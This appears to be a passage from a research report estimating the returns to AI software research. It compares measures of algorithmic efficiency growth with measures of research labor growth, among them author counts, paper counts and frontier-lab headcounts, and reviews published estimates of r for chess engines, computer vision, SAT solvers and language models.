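The figures so far measure training efficiency rather than inference efficiency. A third measure, sample efficiency, depends on how much data or practice a system needs to perform at a given level. A system may learn from fewer examples by doing more calculation on each one, which improves sample efficiency but not necessarily training efficiency. A 2021 review of reinforcement learning by Florian Dorner found that sample efficiency doubled every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the target score.

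Inference efficiency matters most for automated research, because it determines how many AI researchers a given stock of hardware can run. Outsiders rarely know how much compute a model uses, so *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) inferred it from prices. The paper calculated the cost of running each model on a test by multiplying the amount of text the model read and wrote by the lowest available price. It then estimated how fast the cost of achieving a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. Its largest sample came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

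Prices can also fall because sellers accept lower profits or because chips get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues limited the effect of profits by using open-weight models. Any company can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to costs. The price of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score with them fell 4.6-fold a year. After correcting for hardware costs, which fell by 30 percent a year, they attributed a 3.22-fold yearly decline to algorithms, with a 90 percent interval of 1.54 to 6.75. They found a similar decline, 3.28-fold, on competition mathematics problems.

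This estimate comes from only 35 price points, all for models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When Gundlach and colleagues included all 72 price points for open-weight models, the corrected factor was 0.85, with an interval of 0.43 to 1.70, so there was no clear decline. They suspect that developers of the other models were pursuing different goals, such as speed. But including only frontier models could also exaggerate the trend.

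The measured rate of progress also depends on the target score. When Gundlach and colleagues included closed models and did not correct for hardware, the cost of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell 1.7-fold.

Some of the fall in inference costs may not come from better algorithms. Developers can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it on the outputs of a larger one, so that it performs as well as a model that costs more to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. An estimate of progress based only on inference would include the saving but leave out the extra training compute.

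### Retraining the old models

Most of these studies compare models that different developers built at different times. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead trained old and new designs on the same text to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain.

Researchers began with a small, modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A newer way of keeping the network's internal values in a stable range reduced the compute needed the most, by a factor of 1.87. A better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a better way of representing word order reduced it by a factor of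 1.44. Other changes reduced it by less than 20 percent.

These savings do not multiply. When the researchers reverted four components at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, although the separate results implied 3.55 times. The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced after 2017, while multiplying the individual gains had predicted 21.7 times less. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total saving at this small scale stayed below a factor of 100.

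The researchers next trained both types of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. After they subtracted the error that no model could remove, the Transformer's loss scaled as compute to the power −0.093 and the LSTM's as compute to the power −0.067, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The Transformer with older components had a similar exponent to the modern one, −0.089, so the newer components save a similar proportion of compute at any scale.

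The other innovation whose benefit depended on scale was a better balance between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Two years later, the Chinchilla law showed that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching to the Chinchilla law using the published equations, without training any models.

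Extrapolating to a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023, they accounted for the following gains since 2012:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352 | Yes |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | Yes |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6 | No |
| Total | 3,360 | Mostly |

In logarithmic terms, the two innovations that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total gain. Over 11 years, the total gain averages 0.74 log points a year, or 2.1-fold, while the 2.6-fold gain that does not depend on scale averages only 0.09 log points, or 9 percent a year. Even the 2.6 includes a twofold gain, taken from other studies, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. An earlier version of the paper gave a total gain of 6,930-fold, but the part that does not depend on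 scale was also about 2.6-fold.

These results imply that measured efficiency can rise every year without new inventions. Researchers invented the Transformer in 2017, but its measured benefit kept growing because developers kept using more compute, and it would stop growing if compute did. The measured rate also depends on which older method serves as the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers gains about 63 percent in efficiency a year when compared with LSTMs, but is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers.

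The main weakness is the extrapolation from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 operations to the 2023 budget of about 10^22, five orders of magnitude more. If the true gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total would be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even with the curves anchored to the experimental results. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, since researchers have spent far less time on scaling them than on scaling Transformers. Ho also writes that models improved considerably in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which gains from scale can't easily explain.

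For calculating r, 0.09 is best treated as a low extreme, because it excludes the gains from the Transformer, better data, and better ways of dividing text into pieces. Gundlach and colleagues leave out the last two because they consider the published estimates, up to 3-fold and 1.68-fold, too uncertain. If both estimates were correct and the gains were independent of scale, the factor of 2.6 would become about 13, and the yearly rate would rise to 0.23 log points.

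### Better data, invented or bought

Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain tenfold yearly progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, but their designs do not look different enough for that. Ho suggests that better training data might account for most of the gain, as the researcher Beren Millidge has argued in detail. But Ho is not fully convinced that the gains from data are large enough, and thinks that innovations whose benefit grows with scale were also important. Epoch AI's research collection *AI software progress* counts better data quality as software progress because, like better algorithms, it lets models reach the same capabilities with less compute.

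Early language models learned from largely unfiltered web pages. Developers now filter and rebalance their data, and add text written by other models to teach particular skills. Ho estimates that data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic is in the billions of dollars, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, can greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. That 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

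The evidence that data explains most of the progress is incomplete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded distilled models and still found rapid gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of web datasets in which the best new one was ten times as efficient as a reference dataset, but most of the older ones were within a factor of three of one another. In Ho and colleagues' fit, the data term accounts for most of the progress, but the fit cannot distinguish better data from algorithms that use data better.

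The distinction matters for r because data can improve through new ideas or through spending. Once a researcher has thought of a method for removing duplicated web pages, a company can apply it to any amount of text. But a company has to pay for each new batch of worked examples from doctors or programmers. If these purchases raise efficiency, the numerator of the ratio includes their effect, while a count of researchers leaves out the money spent on the data, so the ratio overstates what the researchers achieved.

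Suppose efficiency grows by 1 log point a year, with half of that coming from purchased data, while research labor grows by 0.86 log points a year. Dividing total efficiency growth by labor growth gives a ratio of 1.16, but counting only the half that researchers produced gives 0.58. An analyst could instead count all the progress and add data spending to research input. That would also lower the ratio if data spending has grown faster than research labor.

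Relying on purchased data would also limit what automated researchers could achieve, because adding more of them would not increase the supply of human expertise. This limit would matter much less if AI systems could make the data themselves. Ho suggests that they might sustain rapid progress just by building better practice tasks for other models. No published estimate of g_A separates purchased data from data that researchers or AI systems improved.

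### How the choice of estimate changes r

The table below calculates r by dividing each estimate by the same growth in research labor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives this growth, 0.86 log points a year, from staff growth at leading AI companies since late 2022. r is therefore above 1 if efficiency grows more than about 2.4-fold a year. It runs from 0.10 for the gains that do not depend on scale to 2.68 for Ho's tenfold guess, and every range in the last column includes 1.

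The ranges are not strictly comparable. Most are 95 percent intervals, but the range for inference prices is a 90 percent interval and the range for Ho's guess is an 80 percent range. The range for the full retraining total reflects only a 25 percent change in the gap between the exponents. Several estimates mostly cover years before 2022, and their ratios are too low if research labor grew more slowly in those years.

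The October 2026 paper that supplies the labor figure uses a weighted average of four efficiency estimates. Half the weight goes to the estimate from inference prices, and a sixth each goes to Ho and colleagues' estimate, the ImageNet estimate and the scale-independent part of the retraining result. The average is 0.92 log points a year, the same as the ImageNet estimate alone.

| Efficiency estimate | Yearly growth | Log points a year | Ratio | Ratio across the range |
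|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, retraining, gains independent of scale | 1.09-fold | 0.09 | 0.10 | none given |
| Hernandez and Brown, matching AlexNet | 1.7-fold | 0.54 | 0.63 | none given |
| Gundlach and colleagues, retraining, all gains | 2.1-fold | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 to 1.11 |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, ImageNet | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.39 to 2.42 |
| Ho and colleagues, 231 language models | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0.68 to 2.15 |
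| Gundlach and colleagues, inference prices | 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 1.36 | 0.50 to 2.22 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, time horizons | 3.5-fold | 1.27 | 1.47 | 0.78 to 4.20 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6-fold | 1.79 | 2.08 | 0.81 to 4.55 |
| Ho's 2026 guess, including post-training | 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.68 | 0.81 to 4.55 |

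## Who counts as research labor, and how fast has it grown?

Estimates of growth in research labor range from 4 percent a year, for researchers in all subjects, to about threefold a year, for staff at the leading AI companies (0.04 to 1.10 in log points). Halving labor growth doubles r, so whom analysts count can matter as much as which efficiency estimate they use. Analysts have counted authors, papers, people in computing occupations and company staff, and some have divided research spending by wages.

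### Authors and papers

The most direct way to measure a research field is to count the people who publish in it. Erdil and colleagues did this with OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly papers tagged by concept. For computer vision, they counted everyone who had written a paper tagged both "computer vision" and "deep learning", while for reinforcement learning they required only one tag.

They give an efficiency doubling time and a simple ratio for each field. Dividing efficiency growth by the ratio recovers the growth in authors:

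| Field | Years | Growth in authors (log points a year) | Growth in percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 0.64 | 89 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 0.46 | 58 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 0.07 | 8 |

SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Both fields were decades old when the counts began. The number of authors in linear programming took more than nine years to double, while the number in computer vision doubled about every 13 months.

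The "deep learning" tag probably exaggerates how fast the number of computer vision researchers grew. Deep learning was still a minority approach in 2012, so the count started from a very small base. Someone who had worked on image recognition for years entered the count only after publishing a deep learning paper. Part of the 0.64 therefore reflects researchers changing methods. A count of everyone working on computer vision would have grown more slowly and given a higher r.

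Author counts also give a student with one paper the same weight as the head of a large research group. They leave out engineers not named on papers and company researchers who do not publish. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the measure they choose, and that they had too little data to make a better-supported choice.

Ho and Whitfill counted papers instead of people, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. For language models, they used papers tagged with both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". They concede that papers are a weak measure of research on language models, because much of the work is training models, and the people who do it may publish nothing.

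Paper counts that cover a longer period and use a broader search show much slower growth than any measure of the recent boom. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that the yearly number of AI papers doubled about every ten years over roughly five decades, or 0.07 log points a year. The number of patents grew at the same long-run rate, but since 2012 it had doubled every two and a half to three years, or 0.23 to 0.28 log points a year.

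Douglas and Verstyuk treat papers as an output of research, while Ho and Whitfill treat them as an input. Both uses are defensible, but they conflict. If the number of papers mainly reflects how much researchers discover, then dividing efficiency growth by paper growth compares two kinds of results and provides little information about effort. Economists have the same problem with patents, which they have used as both input and output.

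### Computing occupations and all researchers

Douglas and Verstyuk measured research labor as the number of computer systems analysts and computer scientists in the United States, using IPUMS, a collection of census and survey records. This count includes many people who have never worked on AI and excludes everyone outside the United States.

Douglas and Verstyuk argue that an overly broad category is harmless if AI researchers are a constant share of it, because the two groups then grow at the same rate. But that share has almost certainly risen. Their evidence on hardware suggests this, since the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. If the AI share of computer scientists rose by the same factor, the number working on AI grew about 0.15 log points a year faster than the occupation as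 a whole.

The occupation seems to have grown slowly. In their model, research output depends on computing capacity with a weight of 0.2 and on labor with a weight of 0.8. Computing capacity doubled about every two years, or 0.35 log points a year, which adds 0.07 log points a year to research output. That alone accounts for the ten-year doubling of papers and patents, so the model implies little growth in employment. The match is approximate, so employment could still have grown by a few percent a year, but not nearly as fast as AI company staff.

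The broadest measure covers researchers in every subject. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth in the effective number of human researchers at no more than 4 percent a year, based on Bloom and colleagues. It adds that population growth, now about 1 percent a year and falling, ultimately limits this rate. The figure is meant to describe research as a whole, so using it as the denominator for AI would give absurd results. If algorithmic efficiency grew by 1 log point a year, for example, r would be 25, even though nearly all the researchers counted work on something else.

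### Staff at frontier laboratories

Employees of the companies building the most advanced models are much closer to the research in question. Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI since the release of ChatGPT is 0.85 log points a year, or annual growth of about 2.3-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites this alongside an estimate, based on Epoch AI data, that headcount at AI laboratories has grown by about 140 percent a year over the same period, which is a factor of 2.4, or 0.88 log points.

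Cunningham and colleagues cite two- to threefold growth in total staff at frontier laboratories (0.69 to 1.10 log points), based on Epoch AI's company data for 2023 to 2025. To get their own r of 1, they use the threefold figure and assume that total research effort, including compute, grew equally fast.

The longest record comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), a study of how easily laboratories can substitute researchers for computing power. It covers headcounts for DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The counts come from PitchBook, a business data provider with roughly one figure per company per year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these counts show that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024, in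 line with Epoch AI's data.

PitchBook does not separate researchers and engineers from product and operations staff. Whitfill and Wu point out that this causes no bias as long as the ratio between the two groups stays constant. That assumption is harder to defend now than when the labs sold few products. Epoch AI analyzed job postings and found that sales and related work had become the largest hiring category at both OpenAI and Anthropic, after a sharp increase over the previous year.

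A changing mix of staff can change r a lot. Suppose a company grows from 1,000 to 2,000 employees in a year while researchers and engineers fall from 60 to 45 percent of the total. Headcount doubles, but the research staff grows only from 600 to 900. If efficiency grows by 1 log point that year, r is 1.44 when calculated from headcount and 2.47 when calculated from research staff.

Technical employees who design chips also count toward hardware progress rather than algorithmic progress, because they make hardware better or cheaper but do not raise algorithmic efficiency. The same job postings included 21 openings at OpenAI for work on custom chips and none at Anthropic, which had no chip program of its own. Postings are only a rough guide to staff, because one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and a team with many openings may not exist yet.

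OpenAI's hiring plans suggest slower growth in 2026. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) reported in March that the company planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of the year as it expanded sales to businesses. Nearly doubling means growth of just under 0.69 log points, compared with the earlier 0.85. Research staff would grow even more slowly if sales takes a disproportionate share of the new jobs.

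Plans don't show how many people companies actually employ, though, and headcount figures are published late. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a company database last updated on November 23, 2026, and a daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's job postings updated two days later. But the staff numbers depend on company disclosures and press reports, and Epoch AI notes that the latest ones for OpenAI and Anthropic are older than the latest revenue figures. The database also aims to count only full-time, permanent employees. The growth rates for 2023 to 2025 are still the best available.

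The growth rate also depends on which laboratories an analyst includes. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have grown from small startups to thousands of employees but remain well behind Google DeepMind. DeepMind is also the slowest-growing of the three, at 1.4-fold a year in the estimates above. For example, combining a laboratory of 3,000 people that grows 1.4-fold with one of 1,000 that grows 2.4-fold gives total growth of 1.65-fold, or 0.50 log points. Averaging the two log growth rates would give 0.61, and using only the smaller laboratory would give 0.88.

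### Spending divided by wages

Bloom and colleagues had no count of everyone whose research might raise US productivity, so they used spending instead. As Erdil and colleagues describe it, they added up official figures for investment in intellectual property and divided the total by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This measure grew by 5.15 percent a year between 1948 and 2014. It covers all research that companies and governments pay for, whatever the researchers' job titles, but it can include equipment as well as labor, as in Clancy's example.

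For AI companies, the method would require data on research spending and a suitable wage. Suppose a company's spending on researchers triples in a year. If pay for a researcher of given ability rises by 20 percent, research labor grows by 0.92 log points. If pay rises by 50 percent, it grows by 0.69 log points. With efficiency growth of 1 log point, r is 1.09 in the first case and 1.44 in the second.

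Good wage data are scarce. Whitfill and Wu found total staff costs in DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and in OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, and divided them by headcount to get average pay. For other companies and years, they relied on job advertisements, news reports and salary websites, and assumed that salary makes up 40 percent of total pay. An average wage calculated from headcount doesn't help measure labor, because dividing staff costs by it returns the same headcount. An independent estimate of labor would need the market wage for a researcher of fixed ability.

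Cunningham and colleagues suggest taking the growth in all research spending, including compute, and subtracting the growth in input prices. They know of no suitable existing price index, since compute prices are falling rapidly while wages are not. Existing estimates of the laboratories' research spending also do not yet cover several years, so there is no established growth rate for AI research spending divided by wages. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish their yearly research spending with their own price index, and to break down staff by seniority and into researchers and engineers.

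Some models instead estimate spending from the number of researchers. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, does this to set its starting value for yearly spending on better algorithms. It starts with a count of about 20,000 people who had written machine learning papers in 2019, assumes there were 50,000 researchers by 2025, and multiplies by annual pay of $100,000 to get $5 billion. Going from 20,000 to 50,000 in six years would be growth of 0.15 log points a year, but the second number is a rough guess, so it is poor evidence of a trend.

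*GATE* also assumes that each additional dollar buys less labor. By default, 1 percent more spending adds about 0.35 percent to labor input, so doubling the budget adds only 27 percent. If spending tripled every year, labor would grow by 0.38 log points a year, compared with 1.10 if it grew in proportion to spending. Efficiency growth of 1 log point a year would then imply an r of 2.6 instead of 0.91. *GATE* gives 0.25 to 1 as the plausible range for the 0.35 figure, so spending alone is a poor guide to labor growth.

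### Drawing the boundary of a field

All these measures require a decision about whose work contributed to the progress. Bloom and colleagues abandoned some of their planned case studies because they could not make that decision. One was the falling price of artificial light. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and the researchers did not know how to construct a research series covering them all. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2021 critique by Guzey and others of the choices made in the remaining cases, which argued that reasonable changes to the measure of research input would alter the findings, especially for computer chips.

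Language models have also drawn on outside research. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which makes neural networks with many layers easier to train. Ho and Whitfill point out that the Transformer's use of residual connections was inspired largely by computer vision. A count of papers on natural language processing leaves out the researchers who did that earlier work.

Counting only one company's staff leaves out even more. OpenAI's headcount, for example, excludes the Google researchers who invented the Transformer, which produced the largest single gain in the retraining experiments.

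Such omissions make r too low if the omitted research grew more slowly than the count, because the count then overstates labor growth, and too high if the omitted research grew faster. Narrow counts usually grow faster than broad ones because they start small, as with chess engines. Ho and Whitfill expect laboratory headcounts to make r too low, since universities have probably added researchers more slowly than the companies have.

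The error from leaving out outside researchers depends on how much they contribute. Suppose laboratory staff grows by 0.86 log points a year, outside researchers grow by 0.20, and efficiency grows by 1.0. If outside researchers account for 10 percent of useful research, total labor grows by 0.79 and r is 1.26, compared with 1.16 when only laboratory staff are counted. If they account for 30 percent, total labor grows by 0.66 and r rises to 1.51.

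Ho and Whitfill also give a reason to think the outside share is small. University researchers rarely have enough compute to test an idea on models as large as those the leading companies train, and many ideas that help small models may fail on large ones. If most outside ideas fail this way, the number of laboratory staff is close to the right measure. Some outside ideas, such as residual connections, do work on large models, but a few famous successes cannot establish the average contribution. Laboratory staff also have to do work before an outside idea improves a frontier model, so credit is hard to divide even when the idea's origin is clear.

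Recruitment from universities also complicates the comparison. When a professor joins OpenAI, the company's headcount rises by one, but the total number of AI researchers does not change. If the professor's earlier work was already improving language models, part of the apparent growth in research labor is only a change of employer. If access to the company's compute makes the professor much more useful, the rise in headcount reflects more real growth in research labor, although part of that gain is due to compute.

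It is sensible to count the people who produced the efficiency gains being measured. Estimates based on hundreds of models from many developers are best compared with staff growth across the whole field, while staff growth at one company is best compared with that company's internal gains, which outsiders cannot see. Cunningham and colleagues estimate efficiency from 231 models across the field, but the staff growth in their measure of research effort comes from a few laboratories. If staff grew more slowly across the field than at those laboratories, this mismatch makes their r of 1 too low.

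### Researcher quality, publishing habits and delays

Even a headcount that includes the right people weights every researcher equally. If a company hires the best candidates first, each new group may be less productive than the last. Headcount then overstates growth in effective labor, and the estimate of r is too low. If a laboratory doubles its staff and the newcomers are permanently 70 percent as productive as the existing researchers, effective labor grows 1.7-fold, or 0.53 log points instead of 0.69. With efficiency growth of 1 log point, the corrected r would be 1.88, compared with 1.44 from headcount.

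Suppose new researchers need a year to become fully productive but then match their colleagues. If headcount grows at a constant percentage rate, beginners remain the same share of the staff, so research labor grows at the same rate as headcount. Headcount overstates labor growth only when hiring accelerates and the share of beginners rises.

The average quality of researchers can also improve. A laboratory that becomes famous or raises pay may attract better researchers, so effective labor grows faster than headcount, and using headcount gives too high an estimate of r. Douglas and Verstyuk assume that average quality has stayed constant, and note that pay in their computing occupations has kept a steady premium over average US wages since 1970. This is some evidence for constant quality across a broad occupation over five decades, but much weaker evidence for it at a few companies competing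 for a small group of specialists.

Dividing spending by wages corrects for quality only if the wage refers to the same kind of worker each year. Erdil and colleagues point out that a college graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015. If a growing share of the population goes to college and the average graduate becomes less exceptional, graduate wages rise more slowly than the wage of a researcher of fixed ability. Dividing by graduate wages then overstates labor growth and makes the estimate of r too low. The opposite happens if graduates become more skilled. Erdil and colleagues also cite Ekerdt and Wu (2023), who argue that dividing by wages may not fully correct for the difference between an average researcher and the next one hired.

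Changes in publishing habits affect the counts of papers and authors. Suppose the number of authors grows by 0.64 log points a year, while each author publishes 5 percent more papers every year without doing more research. The number of papers then grows by 0.69 log points a year. If efficiency grows by 1 log point a year, counting papers instead of authors lowers the estimate of r from 1.56 to 1.45. Author counts also overstate growth in research labor if papers name more people over time for the same amount of work.

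Secrecy has the opposite effect. Developers keep much of their recent work private, including most of what they know about how reinforcement learning improves with scale. As more research moves into companies that do not publish, papers and author lists capture a shrinking share of it, so counts based on them understate labor growth and make the estimate of r too high. This effect is probably small for the computer vision count, which ends in 2022, but publication records are becoming a worse guide to research on frontier models.

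Finally, new researchers take time to affect released models, because they have to learn the company's systems, run experiments and wait for a successful idea to reach a release. A constant delay does not matter if labor has been growing steadily, because last year's growth rate equals this year's. But if staff grows by 0.40 log points in one year and 0.86 in the next, and new hires take a year to affect released models, dividing the second year's efficiency growth by the second year's staff growth makes r too low. The denominator is 0.86, more than twice the 0.40 that could have affected the result. This adds to the error that a burst of hiring causes even when new researchers are productive immediately.

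When hiring slows, the delay makes the estimate of r too high. An analyst who divided efficiency growth in 2026 by OpenAI's planned staff growth for 2026 would be dividing progress made by people hired in earlier years, when staff grew faster, by the slower current growth rate. Using staff growth from a year or two earlier would reduce the error, but the delay is uncertain and probably shorter for a quick change to the training code than for a new model design.

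### How the labor measure changes r

To see the effect of the labor measure alone, hold efficiency growth at 1.0 log point a year, or 2.7-fold, which is close to the main estimate for training language models. The ratio is then 1 divided by labor growth:

| Measure of research labor | Growth (log points a year) | r |
|---|---|---|
| Authors in reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 0.46 | 2.17 |
| Authors in computer vision, 2012–2022 | 0.64 | 1.56 |
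| OpenAI's planned staff growth, 2026 | 0.69 | 1.44 |
| Staff at leading laboratories since late 2022 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Staff at a laboratory growing 3.2-fold a year | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The last row is slightly above the top of Epoch AI's range for 2023 to 2025, but a young company can grow that fast. Anthropic grew faster still in 2023, from 85 to 300 employees, or 1.26 log points. Replacing the computer vision count with the last row's rate lowers r from 1.56 to 0.87 with the same data on algorithms. With efficiency growth at 1.0, r equals 1 when labor grows 2.7-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's two- to threefold range.

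Of the rows in the table, laboratory staff is the closest match for language models in both subject and period. The author counts describe other fields and mostly earlier years, and the 2026 figure is a plan. Laboratory staff growth still probably overstates the growth of research labor, because laboratories also hired sales staff and recruited from universities, and outside research grew more slowly. Less productive new hires would add to this error, while rising researcher quality would offset some of it. On balance, the r of 1.16 from laboratory headcount more likely understates than overstates the ratio of efficiency growth to labor growth. However, this ratio attributes all efficiency growth to researchers, even though their supply of compute was also growing rapidly.

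## What values have been found for software and AI?

Published central estimates of r for software run from 0.83, for a chess engine, to 3.5, for programs that solve logic problems. The estimates for AI lie between 1 and 1.9. Most of the ranges include 1, so progress driven by automated research could either speed up or fade. Only the chess estimate uses a detailed record of both research and progress. Most of the others depend on a single average growth rate of efficiency.

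### The chess engine Stockfish

Whenever the developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines in the world, add an improvement, they estimate how many points it adds to the engine's Elo rating. They have also measured how many points the engine gains from extra computing time, and Erdil and colleagues used that relationship to convert ratings into efficiency:

efficiency gain = exp(ΔE / 142.987)

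ΔE is the gain in Elo points. A change worth 10 points counts as a 7 percent gain in efficiency, because the old version would have needed about 7 percent more computing time to play equally well.

The formula treats every Elo point the same, however strong the engine is. Very strong engines draw most of their games, so extra computing time may add fewer points than it once did. If so, recent rating gains are equivalent to a larger increase in computing time than the formula assumes. Efficiency growth would then have slowed less than estimated, and the estimate of r would be too low.

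Erdil and colleagues measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, a network of computers that checks whether a proposed change helps by playing the modified engine against the current one. A headcount would be a poor measure for a volunteer project, where one contributor may propose a change once a year and another several times a week. The test count includes both successful and failed attempts, and daily figures are public.

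Stockfish's efficiency jumped when it gained a neural network in 2020. If the noise followed a bell curve, a jump that large would be practically impossible, so the fit could distort λ and β to explain that one event. Erdil and colleagues instead used a family of distributions in which large upward jumps are rare but possible. In their model, more research brings more chances of a breakthrough, but a single breakthrough has less influence on the estimated returns.

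This solution is imperfect because histories simulated from the fitted model rarely contain a jump as large as the one in 2020. The Fishtest count also omits the research behind the neural network design, which came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

The best fit gives an r of 0.83. Its exponents imply that doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31 percent and that each doubling of efficiency slows it by about 28 percent. Refitting the model to 100 randomly varied versions of the data gave a standard error of 0.15 for r, so the threshold of 1 is just over one standard error above the estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* converts the standard error into a 95 percent interval of 0.53 to 1.12.

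Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than those for other fields because the data are better. It considers the result weak evidence against self-sustaining software progress, if AI research resembles work on chess engines.

### Do tests measure labor or compute?

Each test requires a person to propose a change and computers to play the games. The daily number of tests can rise because developers have more ideas or because more machines are available to test them. It therefore measures labor and experimental compute together, and is closer to the number of experiments an AI company runs than to the number of researchers it employs.

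The number of tests is also an imperfect measure of compute, because some tests use more games than others. Detecting an improvement half as large takes roughly four times as many games. If improvements have become smaller as the engine has become stronger, the average test has needed more games, and computing time has grown faster than the number of tests.

The chess estimate is not directly comparable with estimates based on authors or staff, because the number of tests includes some of the contribution of compute. If the number of developers grew half as fast as the number of tests, in log points, and extra machines made up the difference, fitting the same efficiency record to the number of developers would double r to about 1.65. That estimate would attribute the machines' contribution to people. This difference in measurement could explain part of the gap between chess and the AI fields.

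### Four fields with one growth rate each

Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference for computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming because they had only an average efficiency growth rate and yearly author counts for each. The table shows how much growth their data covered. The author doublings are calculated from the efficiency doublings and the simple ratio.

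| Field | Years | Efficiency doublings | Author doublings | Simple ratio | Median r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 13.3 | 9.2 | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 4.17 | 3.54 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.51 | 1.08 |

Computer vision has by far the most growth in both efficiency and number of authors, and the narrowest range for r, from 0.8 to 2.4. In linear programming, efficiency rose only ninefold in twenty years and the number of authors doubled about twice. The range for r there is 0.25 to 3.1, so the data hardly show whether r is above or below 1.

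The SAT estimate is the highest, but its efficiency figure is the least direct. In *A time leap challenge for SAT-solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues therefore assumed that the efficiency of SAT algorithms doubled every two years, the traditional doubling time of Moore's law. Progress was faster than that on some SAT problems and much slower on others. If the true doubling time were three years, the simple ratio would fall from 4.2 to 2.8.

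According to Epoch AI's summary, none of the four fields has an estimate of r that is above 1 by a statistically significant margin. That is hard to reconcile with the published range for SAT solvers, which starts at 1.28. But that range was calculated as if the two-year doubling time were known, so it leaves out uncertainty about that time, which is the main reason to doubt the estimate.

The same problem affects the estimate for computer vision. The efficiency doubling time behind it has a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months, and those extremes would give simple ratios of 3.3 and 0.5. The published range for r, which uses only the central estimate of nine months, is narrower.

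The estimates of λ are harder to believe than those of r. Chess is the only one of the five fields with enough data to estimate λ properly, and its estimate is 0.39. The medians for the other four range from 1.26 for linear programming to 2.14 for SAT solvers.

Chess also shows roughly how wrong an estimate from one growth rate can be. In the other four fields, the median r was between 71 and 99 percent of the simple ratio. If the same range applied to Stockfish, an analyst who knew only its average efficiency growth would have estimated an r between 1.7 and 2.4 instead of 0.83. The error could be as large in the other four fields, where nobody knows whether progress was slowing down or speeding up.

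### Estimates from paper counts

In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to AI, using papers as the research input. They estimated an r of 1.89 for language models (90 percent interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). Chan and colleagues, who use these results as their main evidence on diminishing returns, put the central estimates for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning between 1.2 and 1.9.

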